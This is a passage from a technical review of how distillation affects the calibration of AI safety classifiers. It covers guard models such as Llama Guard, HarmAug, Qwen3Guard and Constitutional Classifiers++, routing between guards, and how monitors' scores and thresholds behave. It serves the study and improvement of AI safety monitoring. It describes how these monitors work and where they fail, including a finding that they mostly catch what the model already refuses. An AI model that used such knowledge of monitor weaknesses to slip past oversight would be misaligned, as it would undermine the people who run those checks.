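2. If the teacher's top class is still wrong, some of its probability goes to the correct class. The amount is the smaller of 0.5 · p_top and 0.7 · (p_top − p_true), where p_top is the probability of the wrong top class and p_true that of the correct one.

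The second step needs a correct label for every training example, and it can distort a teacher that was already calibrated. If the teacher gives the question about household cleaners a probability of 0.7, and 70% of such messages are harmful, the target stays at 0.70 when the observed label is "harmful". When the label is "harmless", the target moves down by the smaller of 0.35 and 0.28, to 0.42. The average target is therefore 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.62, so the student learns to understate the probability of harm.

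The paper's results show a much larger error in the same direction. Its headline figures are ECEs computed only on the student's wrong predictions, where the new method beats three other distillation methods on four of the five datasets. But accuracy on wrong predictions is zero by definition, so this "ECE" is just the student's average confidence when it is wrong. Any method that lowers confidence everywhere will improve it. Over all predictions, the new method has the highest ECE on every dataset:

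| Dataset | Classes | Lowest ECE among the other methods | ECE of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 3.9% | 35.9% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 2.1% | 39.4% |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| TREC | 6 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| AG News | 4 | 0.9% | 6.1% |

On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the student is right about 94% of the time. If nearly all of its calibration error is underconfidence, its average confidence is about 58%. *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* acknowledges this underconfidence and argues that it is safer than overconfidence. That may be true for a system that sends uncertain cases to a person, but a moderation system that treats 0.58 as a probability would badly underestimate how often the student is right.

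The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones on Banking77, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.83 for plain distillation, so a temperature below 1 might recover much of the lost calibration. The calibration results don't include a student trained with plain distillation or one trained on hard labels.

### From many classes to two

The harm done by cut labels should carry over to a yes-or-no safety task, because nothing in the argument about the loss depends on the number of classes. The size of the effect will not. Rounding changes a label by the teacher's doubt, which is 1 minus its confidence. A language model is often unsure which of thousands of tokens comes next, so rounding changes its labels a great deal. If a guard gives 90% of messages a confidence of 0.99 and the other 10% a confidence of 0.7, the average doubt is

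0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039.

For a student that reproduces its targets, rounding can then add at most 3.9 percentage points to the ECE, compared with the 21 to 39 points in the language-model experiment. About three quarters of the increase would come from the uncertain tenth of messages, where the error could rise by as much as 30 points.

A student should also inherit its teacher's overconfidence or underconfidence when there are only two classes, because the loss pulls the student's probability towards the teacher's. Softening the teacher's labels should so improve the student's calibration if the teacher is overconfident and worsen it if not. An engineer needs some observed labels to find out whether the teacher is overconfident.

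Mixup would probably be much less effective for safety classifiers. On CIFAR-100, 99% of random pairs of images come from different classes, so nearly every blend has a graded target. If 3% of a safety dataset is harmful, only 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 6%, of random pairs combine a harmful message with a harmless one. The other blends keep a target of 0 or 1. Balancing the dataset would raise the share to half, but also change the base rate that the student learns. Two messages also can't be averaged the way pixels can, so the blending would have to happen in the network's internal representations.

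The gains in accuracy depend most on having many classes. With 100 classes, a soft label shows which wrong answers are nearly right, and overconfidence hides that information. This may explain part of the strong correlation that Kim, Park and colleagues found, which they did not test with two classes. *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* tested its method on two yes-or-no tasks and improved accuracy over plain distillation by 0.1 and 0.6 points, compared with 10.4 points for a smaller student on Banking77. The paper's explanation is that with two classes its correction does little more than change the temperature.

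## Credit card complaints: a teacher-trained and an outcome-trained classifier compared

Safety datasets rarely record more than someone's judgment of a message, so it is hard to tell how far a teacher's probabilities are from the truth. Consumer complaints are easier to work with because each one ends in a recorded result. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses credit card complaints to compare a student trained on a teacher's soft labels with one trained on the recorded results. The paper starts from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of several candidate answers. Its developer, TypeSafe, evaluates Jev against the predictions of larger models, which measures agreement with a teacher.

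### The teacher's error and the sample size

The bound that Menon and colleagues derived contains a term for the teacher's error that more examples do not shrink. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate the effect exactly for a simple case, in which a student predicts a number (not yet a probability) from d features by least squares. The outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². The teacher weighs the features slightly wrongly, which gives it a mean squared systematic error B, and its labels have random noise with variance τ². After n training examples, the student's expected squared distance from the best possible prediction is

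trained on outcomes: σ² · d / (n − d − 1)

trained on the teacher: B + τ² · d / (n − d − 1).

The noise terms shrink towards zero as n grows, but B stays. If the teacher's labels are less noisy than the outcomes, they give the better student only while n is below

d + 1 + d(σ² − τ²) / B.

In the paper's numerical example, d = 5, σ² = 1.3, τ² = 0.7 and B = 0.238, so the crossover is at 6 + 5 × 0.6 / 0.238 = 18.6 examples. The table applies the paper's formulas to four sample sizes. The last two columns are for a student trained on a weighted average of both labels, using the best weight for each sample size.

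| Training examples | Error, outcomes only | Error, teacher only | Error, best blend | Teacher's weight in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 27 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 95 | 0.073 | 0.277 | 0.062 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 0.027 | 0.252 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

The blend beats both pure students at every size, though by 250 examples the teacher adds almost nothing.

The figure of 18.6 applies only to this example and doesn't show how many messages a guard model needs. The crossover takes more examples when there are more features and fewer when the teacher is worse. The formula also uses the same number of examples for both students, but a teacher can usually label far more messages than people can. With unlimited teacher labels, the noise averages out and only B remains. A student trained on outcomes then needs 34 examples to do better.

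Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a similar result for more flexible models. In the problems they construct, the teacher smooths its predictions too heavily. A student that matches the teacher keeps an error above a fixed amount at any sample size, however the engineer tunes it. Their remedy uses labelled examples and repeats two steps:

1. The engineer fits a model of the teacher's type to the student's errors on the labelled examples.
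2. That model estimates the student's errors on new, unlabelled examples, and the student moves to correct them.

The test used photographs from ten classes, with distorted images as the new examples. Plain matching had a slightly lower log loss when the distortion was mild, but the new method did better when it was severe. The new method requires refitting the teacher in every round, so it does not suit a teacher that is available only through a provider's servers.

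A student does not always inherit all of its teacher's error. In the numerical example, a student given only three of the five features can reproduce only 0.075 of the teacher's error of 0.238, and the rest acts as noise in its labels. The missing features carried real information, so leaving them out adds 0.080 to the student's error. With enough data, its total error is therefore 0.155, lower than the teacher's. This depends on which features are missing, and dropping others could make the student worse than its teacher.

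Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, also find that a student trained only on a teacher's predictions can end up better or much worse than the teacher. In linear regression, a mix of the two models' predictions beats the teacher for almost every choice of settings, provided the weight is right. If t is the teacher's prediction, s the student's and y the outcome, the best weight on the student is

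w = E[(y − t)(s − t)] / E[(s − t)²].

An engineer can estimate the denominator from unlabelled examples, but not the numerator, because it contains the label y. Dang and colleagues prove that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the weight, and that a small labelled sample is enough to estimate it.

### Errors of scale and errors of weighting

For yes-or-no outcomes, Sudjianto and Burakov assume that the evidence about an item combines as a weighted sum. The cumulative normal curve Φ turns that sum into a probability, much as the logistic function does with a logit.

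Suppose a teacher gives each piece of evidence the right relative weight but makes every sum twice as large as it should be. When it returns a probability of 0.90, its sum is 1.28 but the correct sum is 0.64, so only 74% of such items are positive. Dividing every sum by a temperature of 2 restores the true probabilities exactly.

Suppose there are two independent clues, and only the first predicts the outcome. The first clue has a weight of 1 in the true probability, but the teacher gives it 0.5 and gives the irrelevant clue 0.87. The teacher's Brier score exceeds that of the true probabilities by 0.086. Always forecasting 0.5 would do slightly better, with an excess of 0.083. The best possible recalibration divides the teacher's weighted sums by about 2.6 and lowers the excess to 0.063, so nearly three quarters of it remains. If the teacher's two weights are swapped, recalibration only lowers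 the excess from 0.024 to 0.022.

The remaining error comes from items that have the same score but different true probabilities. Calibration checks can't find it, because the recalibrated teacher is perfectly calibrated and would have an ECE of zero with enough test data.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, use "grouping loss" for the variance in true probability among cases with the same score. Suppose 100 messages all score 0.70, but half are of a kind that is harmful 95% of the time and half are of a kind that is harmful 45% of the time. The score is right on average, but the grouping loss still adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the Brier score. Adjusting the score can't separate the two kinds, because both would get the same new score. An evaluator can look for the problem by grouping messages with the same score according to their content,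 such as topic, and comparing how often the messages in each group are harmful.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on six pretrained language models and 14 hate-speech datasets. Of five recalibration methods, isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, improved decisions most. Methods that used the text again, such as retraining a model's last layer, improved them further. An estimate based on the grouping loss explained about half of the variation in that further improvement, while ECE, AUC and the Brier score each explained a tenth or less. An engineer therefore learns very little from a low ECE about whether more training would help.

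The result about temperature in Sudjianto and Burakov's model assumes that half of all outcomes are positive and that the teacher's average score is also one half, which is seldom true in moderation. Under that assumption, there is no offset to correct. If the teacher's average score is above the base rate, its scores also need a downward shift, such as the one Platt scaling provides.

### The complaint data and the models

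When someone complains about a credit card to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency, the card company closes the complaint with money, with some other remedy or with only an explanation. The classifiers had to predict whether the customer would get money. They saw the company's name, the type of issue and the customer's own account. The 231,521 complaints were split by year:

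| Received | Complaints | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 37,520 | Training the teacher |
| 2019–2023 | 97,835 | Training the students on 64,000, with 4,000 more to decide when to stop |
| 2024 | 34,957 | Recalibration, using 5,000 |
| 2025–2026 | 61,209 | Testing, using 10,000 |

Payments became rarer over time. They ended 20.6% of complaints in the teacher's years and 16.9% of those in the test sample.

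The teacher is a logistic regression on the complaint's words, word pairs, company and issue. It stands in for the kind of scorecard a bank might already have. Both students are Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba language model with about half a billion parameters, fine-tuned by training small added matrices. One student was trained on the teacher's probabilities and the other on what the companies did.

The next table gives the total loss per 1,000 complaints, assuming that a bank reviews every complaint with a probability above 0.2. A needless review counts as a loss of 0.2 and a missed payment case as a loss of 0.8. The teacher's scores were recalibrated on complaints from 2024, but the students' scores were not.

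| Model | Mean forecast (true share 0.169) | Brier score | AUC | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast at the 2024 rate | 0.171 | 0.141 | 0.50 | 135.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained for the task | 0.509 | 0.364 | 0.73 | 100.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, recalibrated | 0.204 | 0.137 | 0.73 | 100.7 |
| Teacher, recalibrated | 0.183 | 0.124 | 0.77 | 90.0 |
| Student trained on the teacher | 0.143 | 0.121 | 0.78 | 89.6 |
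| Frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on outcomes | 0.186 | 0.121 | 0.79 | 85.4 |
| Student trained on outcomes | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.80 | 82.7 |

### The two students

The student trained on the teacher had almost the same cost as the teacher, with a difference of 0.4 per 1,000 complaints (95% interval from 3.1 lower to 2.1 higher). The student trained on outcomes had a cost 7.3 lower than the teacher's (3.8 to 10.9). This 8% reduction is equivalent to about nine fewer missed cases per 1,000 complaints. At a threshold of 0.3, the costs were closer together, at 100.1 for the teacher, 100.4 for its student and 97.3 for the student trained on outcomes.

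The choice of labels seems to have mattered more than training the network. Sudjianto and Burakov also fitted a logistic regression to the internal representation of an unchanged Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the recorded outcomes as labels. This simpler model's cost was 4.2 lower (0.9 to 7.6) than that of the fully trained student that learned from the teacher.

The student's Brier score, however, was better than its teacher's by 0.0029 (0.0015 to 0.0044). This fits the theoretical case in which a student cannot copy all of its teacher's mistakes, though the paper does not test that explanation. The inherited error is clear in the cost of decisions at a threshold of 0.2 but less clear in the probabilities overall.

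Neither student is clearly better calibrated. The teacher-trained student's mean forecast was 0.143, 2.6 percentage points too low, and the outcome-trained student's was 0.194, 2.5 points too high. Both therefore have an ECE of at least about 2.5%. The outcome-trained student's forecasts were too high on average possibly because companies paid out more often in the training years than in the test years.

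The Brier scores also leave it unclear which student is better calibrated. The outcome-trained student's score was better by 0.0020, but the interval runs from 0.0041 better to 0.0001 worse, and its better ranking could explain the whole difference. A fairer test of calibration would recalibrate both students on the 2024 complaints, as the paper did for the teacher, and then compare the remaining error.

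### Recalibrating a larger model

Qwen3-30B was not trained for this task. It chose among lettered answers, and the probabilities it gave the letters served as its forecast. It ranked complaints fairly well, but its probabilities were far too high and too extreme. For the three tenths of complaints that it rated highest, its forecasts were close to 1, but only 28% to 33% of those customers got money. Its calibration slope was 0.128, so its log-odds were about eight times too large.

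Recalibration cut its Brier score from 0.364 to 0.137 and left its AUC at 0.73. The simple teacher still did better, with a Brier score lower by 0.0133 (interval 0.0101 to 0.0166) and a decision loss lower by 10.7 per 1,000 complaints (6.6 to 15.1). The theory predicts this pattern for a model that weighs the evidence wrongly. The correction also carried over imperfectly to later complaints. The recalibrated forecasts averaged 0.204 in the test years, even though customers got money about as often as in 2024.

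At a threshold of 0.2, recalibration did not reduce the cost. This is less surprising given the proof by Perez-Lebel and colleagues that miscalibration does no harm wherever the raw and corrected scores lead to the same decision. At a threshold of 0.3, recalibration lowered the cost from 136.7 to 116.0, barely below the 118.4 of a constant forecast.

Qwen3-30B's forecasts also depended on which answers it could choose from. Its mean probability of a payment was 0.51 with three answers, but fell to 0.31 when the two answers without a payment were merged into one, although the event was the same. For a typical complaint, the merger multiplied or divided the odds of a payment by about 56. An engineer who used such a model as a teacher would get very different soft labels from the two lists, and a correction fitted to one list would not suit the other. The two students had seen both formats in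 random order during training, and their odds changed by only about 5% and 17%.

### A check that accepts a constant forecast

Sudjianto and Burakov also apply a calibration check that goes back to Alan Turing's statistical work in the Second World War. If q is the probability that a model gave to what actually happened, the check averages

V = (1 − q) / q

over all items. A calibrated model has an average of 1. Among items scored 0.7, for example, 70% have a V of 0.3/0.7 and 30% have a V of 0.7/0.3, so the average is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

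The constant forecast passes with 0.99, as expected of a calibrated forecast that carries no information. The recalibrated Qwen3-30B gets 0.96. The student trained on outcomes gets 1.70 and fails. An evaluator who relied on this check alone would accept the constant forecast and reject the student, even though the student has the best Brier score, AUC and cost.

This is partly a fault of the particular check, though the paper presents it as a limit of calibration checks in general. An untrained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B passes with 0.95, although its mean forecast of 0.262 overstates payments by more than nine percentage points. A comparison of the means would show this error. Errors in opposite directions evidently cancel in the average of V.

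The best model's failure may also reflect a real calibration problem. Two thirds of its total comes from the 100 complaints (1%) with the largest V. Their average V is about 113, which corresponds to a predicted probability below 1% for what happened. A few such cases can arise by chance, but they may also mean that the model is overconfident at the extremes. The teacher-trained model gets 1.32, so it is the better calibrated of the two on this measure.

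### Limits of the experiment

Sudjianto and Burakov trained each student only once and computed their intervals by resampling the test complaints, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. They also used a single training set size, so the experiment cannot identify the size below which the teacher's labels would have been the better choice. They did not train a student on the teacher's rounded labels, so the results compare soft labels only with observed ones.

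Unlike the teachers that engineers use for safety classifiers, this one is much simpler than its students and was trained on fewer and older complaints. The outcome-trained student had labels that were both real and newer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A large, recently trained teacher might have left much less room for improvement. It might also have left more, since a student that faithfully copied the raw forecasts of Qwen3-30B would have overstated payments threefold.

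The formulas assume that the features are normally distributed and that the student's representation of the input is fixed. In simulations with more extreme feature values, the outcome-trained student's error was 35% higher than the formula predicts with 12 examples and 7% higher with 95. The complaint models meet neither assumption, so the experiment can confirm only the direction of the predictions.

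Even the observed labels record the company's decision, which may differ from what the customer deserved. Companies categorize their own responses, as National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Releases Federal Consumer Financial Complaint Data* explains. *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) found that complaints from low-income and African American zip codes were 30% less likely to end in a payment. The gap was small under the Obama administration and grew substantially under Trump. The teacher's training years span both administrations, so some of its error may reflect a change in how companies treated the same kind of complaint. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, by the same researchers, concludes that customers' financial sophistication and willingness to press their case strongly affect who gets paid.

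The complaints are also a selective sample, because the CFPB published a customer's account only with the customer's consent. When it stopped publishing these accounts in August 2026, it described them as unverified, one-sided and less than representative. A classifier trained on the outcomes learns any unfairness in the companies' decisions, and it scores higher for doing so when tested against the same kind of outcome. Past decisions by content moderators would have the same weakness as labels for a safety classifier.

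## HarmAug and other small classifiers distilled from guard models

HarmAug (Lee et al., ICLR 2025) includes one of the few published comparisons of soft and hard labels for training a small safety classifier. Hard labels did better, and Lee and colleagues used them throughout. The teacher is Llama Guard 3, and the student is DeBERTa-v3-large, a 435-million-parameter network that reads the whole text at once and returns one harm score.

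### The loss and the training data

The loss has two parts with equal weights:

L = 0.5 · KL(teacher ‖ student) + 0.5 · cross-entropy(label, student)

Together they pull the student's score towards (t + y)/2, the average of the teacher's probability t and the label y.

Lee and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a public dataset with yes-or-no labels, and on synthetic examples. A language model wrote 100,000 harmful prompts, and the researchers used each one three times, with a refusal, with a harmful answer and with no answer, to make 300,000 examples. These had no labels, so the researchers thresholded the teacher's probability at 0.5 and used the result as the label in the loss.

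The hard-label setting changes only the first part of the loss, where it replaces t with 0 or 1. If the training followed the formula as written, the student's targets were:

| Message | Teacher's score | Label in the second part | Target with soft labels | Target with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, labelled harmful | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| WildGuardMix, labelled harmless | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
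| Machine-written | 0.7 | 1 (cut) | 0.85 | 1 |
| Machine-written | 0.4 | 0 (cut) | 0.20 | 0 |

Both settings mix soft and hard targets. On machine-written messages, half of the "soft" student's training signal still comes from thresholded labels. The "hard" student gets a target of 0.5 whenever the teacher and WildGuardMix disagree.

### Why the student outscores its teacher

Lee and colleagues measured F1 and AUPRC on four datasets. The student's average AUPRC was 0.836, compared with 0.772 for the teacher (0.767 in the paper's appendix).

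| Dataset | Teacher | Student without machine-written messages | Student with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

The whole lead comes from ToxicChat. On the other three datasets the teacher averages 0.867 and the student 0.863.

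The student's ToxicChat result probably comes more from the WildGuardMix labels than from its teacher. WildGuard, which was trained on the same dataset, also scores much higher on ToxicChat than Llama Guard 3, with an F1 of 70.8 against 53.8 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Lee and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on the dataset's labels alone, so it is hard to tell how much the teacher contributed.

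### The temperature test

Lee and colleagues compared soft and hard labels by dividing the teacher's logits by different temperatures and training a student on each version. A temperature of 0, which rounds the teacher's probabilities to hard labels, gave the highest average AUPRC.

The better ranking from hard labels is somewhat surprising. Any temperature above zero preserves the order of the teacher's scores, so a student that copied them perfectly would rank messages equally well at all of these temperatures. A student that copied the rounded labels perfectly would rank messages worse, because it would return only 0 and 1. The advantage of hard labels must therefore come from how an imperfect student generalises.

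The test cannot show which student is better calibrated, because AUPRC, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores.

The loss does not settle the question either. Suppose the teacher returns 0.7 for messages like the earlier one about household cleaners, and 60% of them are harmful. If they come from WildGuardMix and the student cannot tell them apart, the score that minimizes its loss is 0.65 with soft labels and 0.80 with hard ones, so soft labels bring the score closer to the actual share of harmful messages. If 95% of the messages were harmful, the scores would be about 0.83 and 0.98, and hard labels would bring the score closer.

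One possible explanation for the AUPRC result is that the teacher is saturated. The paper prints 16 of the machine-written prompts with Llama Guard 3's scores, and 12 of them score 0.98 or more. Rounding the 16 scores to 0 or 1 would change them by only 0.056 on average, and three prompts account for most of that. These prompts are illustrations, not a random sample, but if they are typical, the soft labels carried little information beyond the hard labels. Saturation would explain why soft labels didn't help, but not why they did worse. Some of the difference may be noise, since the main result had a standard deviation of 0.006 over three training runs.

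The teacher's middling scores may also be unreliable. Two of the printed prompts ask in nearly the same words for a detailed description of cruelty towards people because of their beliefs or affiliations, but one scores 0.75 and the other 0.99. If such differences are mostly accidental, rounding removes noise that would otherwise worsen the student's ranking. Llama Guard 3 is also imperfectly calibrated, with an average ECE of 9.5% in the test by Lek and colleagues.

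The student may already have learned most of what it could from the labels in the second part of the loss. These labels stayed the same at every temperature, and the teacher produced the ones for the machine-written messages.

A high temperature makes the teacher's scores less informative by moving them toward 0.5. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 at a temperature of 2 and 0.71 at 5, and in the limit every message gets 0.5. At that limit, half of the loss carries no information about which messages are harmful. A decline in AUPRC at high temperatures is therefore not evidence against using the teacher's unaltered probabilities. Only the comparison between temperatures of 0 and 1 is relevant to that question.

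Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training each student on only one type of label (the teacher's probabilities, its rounded verdicts or the dataset's labels) and comparing the students' Brier scores on independently labelled messages. Anthropic has since compared soft and hard labels for its own classifiers.

### Later tests of the released classifier

No one appears to have published an ECE or Brier score for the HarmAug student. The closest thing to a calibration check in the original paper is an experiment that used the student instead of its teacher as the scorer in automated safety testing. The average reward was 0.83 with the student as scorer, and the teacher gave the resulting prompts an average of 0.82. The two models agree on average on prompts that the student scores as harmful, but this isn't evidence that they agree on less extreme scores or that the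 teacher is right.

On Lee and colleagues' model card, the student gives a request for bomb-making instructions an "unsafe score" of 0.9999. The score is 0.0000 when a refusal follows the request. Both classifications are correct, but a wrong score this extreme would add a lot to the log loss.

Mozilla.ai has since packaged the classifier for other developers. Its documentation page, *HarmAug-Guard*, calls the score the "unsafe probability", gives a default threshold of 0.5 and suggests lowering it to catch borderline content. The page reports F1, recall and false positive rates. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 28.8% of those in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

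The second figure implies a minimum calibration error. Every flagged prompt scored at least 0.5, so the mean score on OR-Bench was at least 0.288 × 0.5 = 0.144, although none of the prompts was harmful. The ECE for the harm probability is therefore at least 14.4% on this set, and closer to 29% if the wrongly flagged prompts have scores as extreme as those on the model card. OR-Bench is designed to provoke false alarms, so the error on ordinary traffic is surely lower, but operators who read the score as a probability have no figure for that error.

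### Soft labels in a compressed Llama Guard

Meta used soft labels to train a guard model small enough to run on a phone. In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) started from a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters. They removed a quarter of its layers, stored each weight in 4 bits and kept only the 20 output tokens that a guard needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. The resulting model takes up 440 megabytes.

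The student model was trained with a cross-entropy loss to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher's output at each token. The paper calls the teacher Llama Guard 2 in one place and Llama Guard 3 in another. Distillation raised F1 on Meta's internal test data by 1.3 percentage points over standard fine-tuning.

This result does not necessarily contradict HarmAug, because the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared soft labels with the same teacher's rounded verdicts. Fedorov and colleagues compared soft labels with the labels in the training data, so their gain could come from the teacher's better verdicts as well as from the use of soft labels.

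Fedorov and colleagues also write that distillation helps the student learn the "posterior distribution over unsafe categories". This is a claim about probabilities, but the paper supports it only with F1 scores and false positive rates. The compressed guard wrongly flags 8.4% of harmless English items, compared with 9.0% for the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B and 4.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

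*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports calibration figures for uncompressed Llama Guard models. Its self-supervised training, which makes a guard's verdicts more stable when a message is reworded, cut their ECE by 35% to 40% on BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot answers. With the paper's "Robust (Mean)" variant, ECE was still 26.2% for the 1-billion-parameter guard and 22.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

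### Passing hard messages to the larger guard

A well-calibrated student could in principle handle easy messages itself and pass uncertain ones to its teacher. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, tested this with Llama Guard 3-1B and the 8-billion-parameter version. On WildGuardMix, the small guard has an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71, but with a perfect router that sent only 5.3% of messages to the large guard, the two together would reach 0.81.

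The simplest router sends a message to the large guard when the small guard's score is between about 0.11 and 0.89. It identified the messages that only the large guard classifies correctly with an average F1 of 0.35. Temperature scaling lowered the F1 to 0.26, and two other recalibration methods lowered it to 0.31.

The drop after temperature scaling occurs because the router's range stays fixed while the scores change. Scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so no information is lost, but different messages fall inside the range. With a temperature of 2, for example, the range from 0.11 to 0.89 covers original scores from 0.015 to 0.985, so the router sends on many more messages. Adjusting the range would restore the earlier result exactly.

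*SafeRoute* also argues that even a perfectly calibrated small guard's score does not show whether the large guard would do better. A score of 0.5 indicates that a message is difficult for the small guard, but it may be just as difficult for the large one. The paper's router is a small network that takes the small guard's internal representation as input and learns from examples where only the large guard was right. It reached an F1 of 0.50.

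### Hard labels and class weights

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (August 2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues used only hard labels to train classifiers that run on CPUs. They had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts, sorted its verdicts into seven kinds of harm, and trained students ranging from a word-count model to a language model with half a billion parameters.

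Unusually, the students were tested on 6,361 prompts whose labels did not come from the teacher. The half-billion-parameter student caught 70.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless ones, compared with 73.6% and 4.8% for the teacher.

The recipe reports no calibration measure, and one of its steps makes the scores too high on purpose. Some kinds of harm are rare in the training data, so the loss gives positive examples of each kind a weight w, the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. For a group of messages of which the teacher labels a share q positive, the loss is then smallest at

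s = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

Self-harm has about 1,300 positive examples, which gives it a weight of about 8.6. If the teacher labels 10% of a group of messages as self-harm, the score that minimizes the student's loss on those messages is 0.49. At 30%, it is 0.79. A threshold of 0.5 on these scores corresponds to a probability of about 0.10.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues call this weighting the only decisive ingredient of their recipe. Without it, the average F1 over the seven categories fell from 0.42 to 0.25 in a small test network, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 49% to 26%. But they kept the threshold at 0.5 in both cases. In theory, an unweighted student with a threshold of 0.10 for self-harm would flag the same messages and keep its scores readable as estimates of how often the teacher would flag them. An engineer who already has a weighted student can get these estimates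 back by dividing the odds, s/(1 − s), by w.

Their test set is not well suited to measuring calibration, although its labels are independent. About 91% of the prompts are harmful, and the harmless ones are weighted towards prompts that look harmful. A classifier calibrated on ordinary traffic would look badly underconfident about harm on this set.

Compressing a classifier after training can also change its scores. Converting the half-billion-parameter student to 8-bit weights lowered its average F1 on the main test from 0.50 to 0.47. The paper suggests this happened because borderline scores crossed the threshold. Calibration checks should therefore use the compressed model that will be deployed.

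### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen3Guard's developers kept hard labels but added a third one, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. They constructed it in four steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled the half that they had not seen.
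4. Where the verdicts conflicted, the message became "controversial".

This works because the mix of examples shifts a model's scores. The team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive. (The report's description of the two models contradicts this, since it says that extra safe examples produced the strict one.)

In an ideal case, doubling the safe examples in a balanced dataset halves the odds of harm that a model assigns, so the model flags only messages whose probability of harm would exceed two thirds under balanced training. Doubling the unsafe examples instead lowers that threshold to one third. The two models then disagree on messages between one third and two thirds. These messages are labeled "controversial", which works as a very coarse soft label for that range. The actual mixes came from tuning on a validation set, so the real range may differ.

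In the later distillation step, the team split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels of the other. The finished guard was trained to generate one of the three verdicts, not to match the teacher's probabilities.

The third verdict leaves the harm score ambiguous. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 and "controversial" another 0.4, the score is 0.4 or 0.8 depending on whether the operator counts controversial content as harmful. The Qwen team reports F1 for both readings but no calibration measure. Lek and colleagues tested all three sizes, counting controversial content as unsafe:

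| Size | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.6% | 0.136 | 0.52 |
| 4 billion | 14.2% | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| 8 billion | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

The smallest version is only slightly worse calibrated than the largest, so size seems to matter less here than whatever the three versions share, such as their labels and policy.

### Retraining a guard without losing its old scores

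Distillation can also keep an existing guard from changing too much. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, retrained Qwen3Guard on hard labels so that it would depend less on how bluntly a request is worded. The retrained guard wrongly flagged more harmless messages that contain alarming words. To limit this, Karne added a term for harmless training messages that penalises the new guard for moving away from the old guard's probabilities:

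L = −log s_label + w · Σ_k s_k · log(s_k / t_k)

Here s_k and t_k are the new and old probabilities of verdict k, and w is the weight of the added term. Only the first part applies to harmful messages.

The term reduces the change in a score but doesn't prevent it. With only two verdicts, the loss for a harmless message that the old guard scored 0.30 is lowest at a score of 0.12 when w is 1, and at 0.27 when w is 10. Without the term, training would push the score towards 0.

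Adding the term to otherwise identical training lowered the false positive rate on XSTest from 6.8% to 4.8%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Recall on the requests the retraining targeted fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Karne also tried weights from 0.3 to 10 and found little difference in either figure.

The probabilities may still differ greatly between those weights. For a harmless message that the old guard scored 0.01, a weight of 0.3 allows the odds of harm to fall by a factor of about 28, and a weight of 10 by a factor of only 1.1. Karne's tests would not detect such a shift, because he resets each guard's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. He reports no ECE or Brier score. In one variant, trained without ordinary harmless messages, that threshold rose to 0.9995, which means the guard scored 1% of ordinary harmless prompts at least that high.

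## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also sets its classifiers' thresholds by how much ordinary traffic they flag, and it has trained the same classifier on both soft and hard labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that language models use to write the training examples.

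### A probe and a second classifier

The first stage is a linear probe. While Claude reads a message and writes its answer, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, and z_t is the logit of the harm score. The probe adds almost no compute because it reuses activations that Claude has already produced. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

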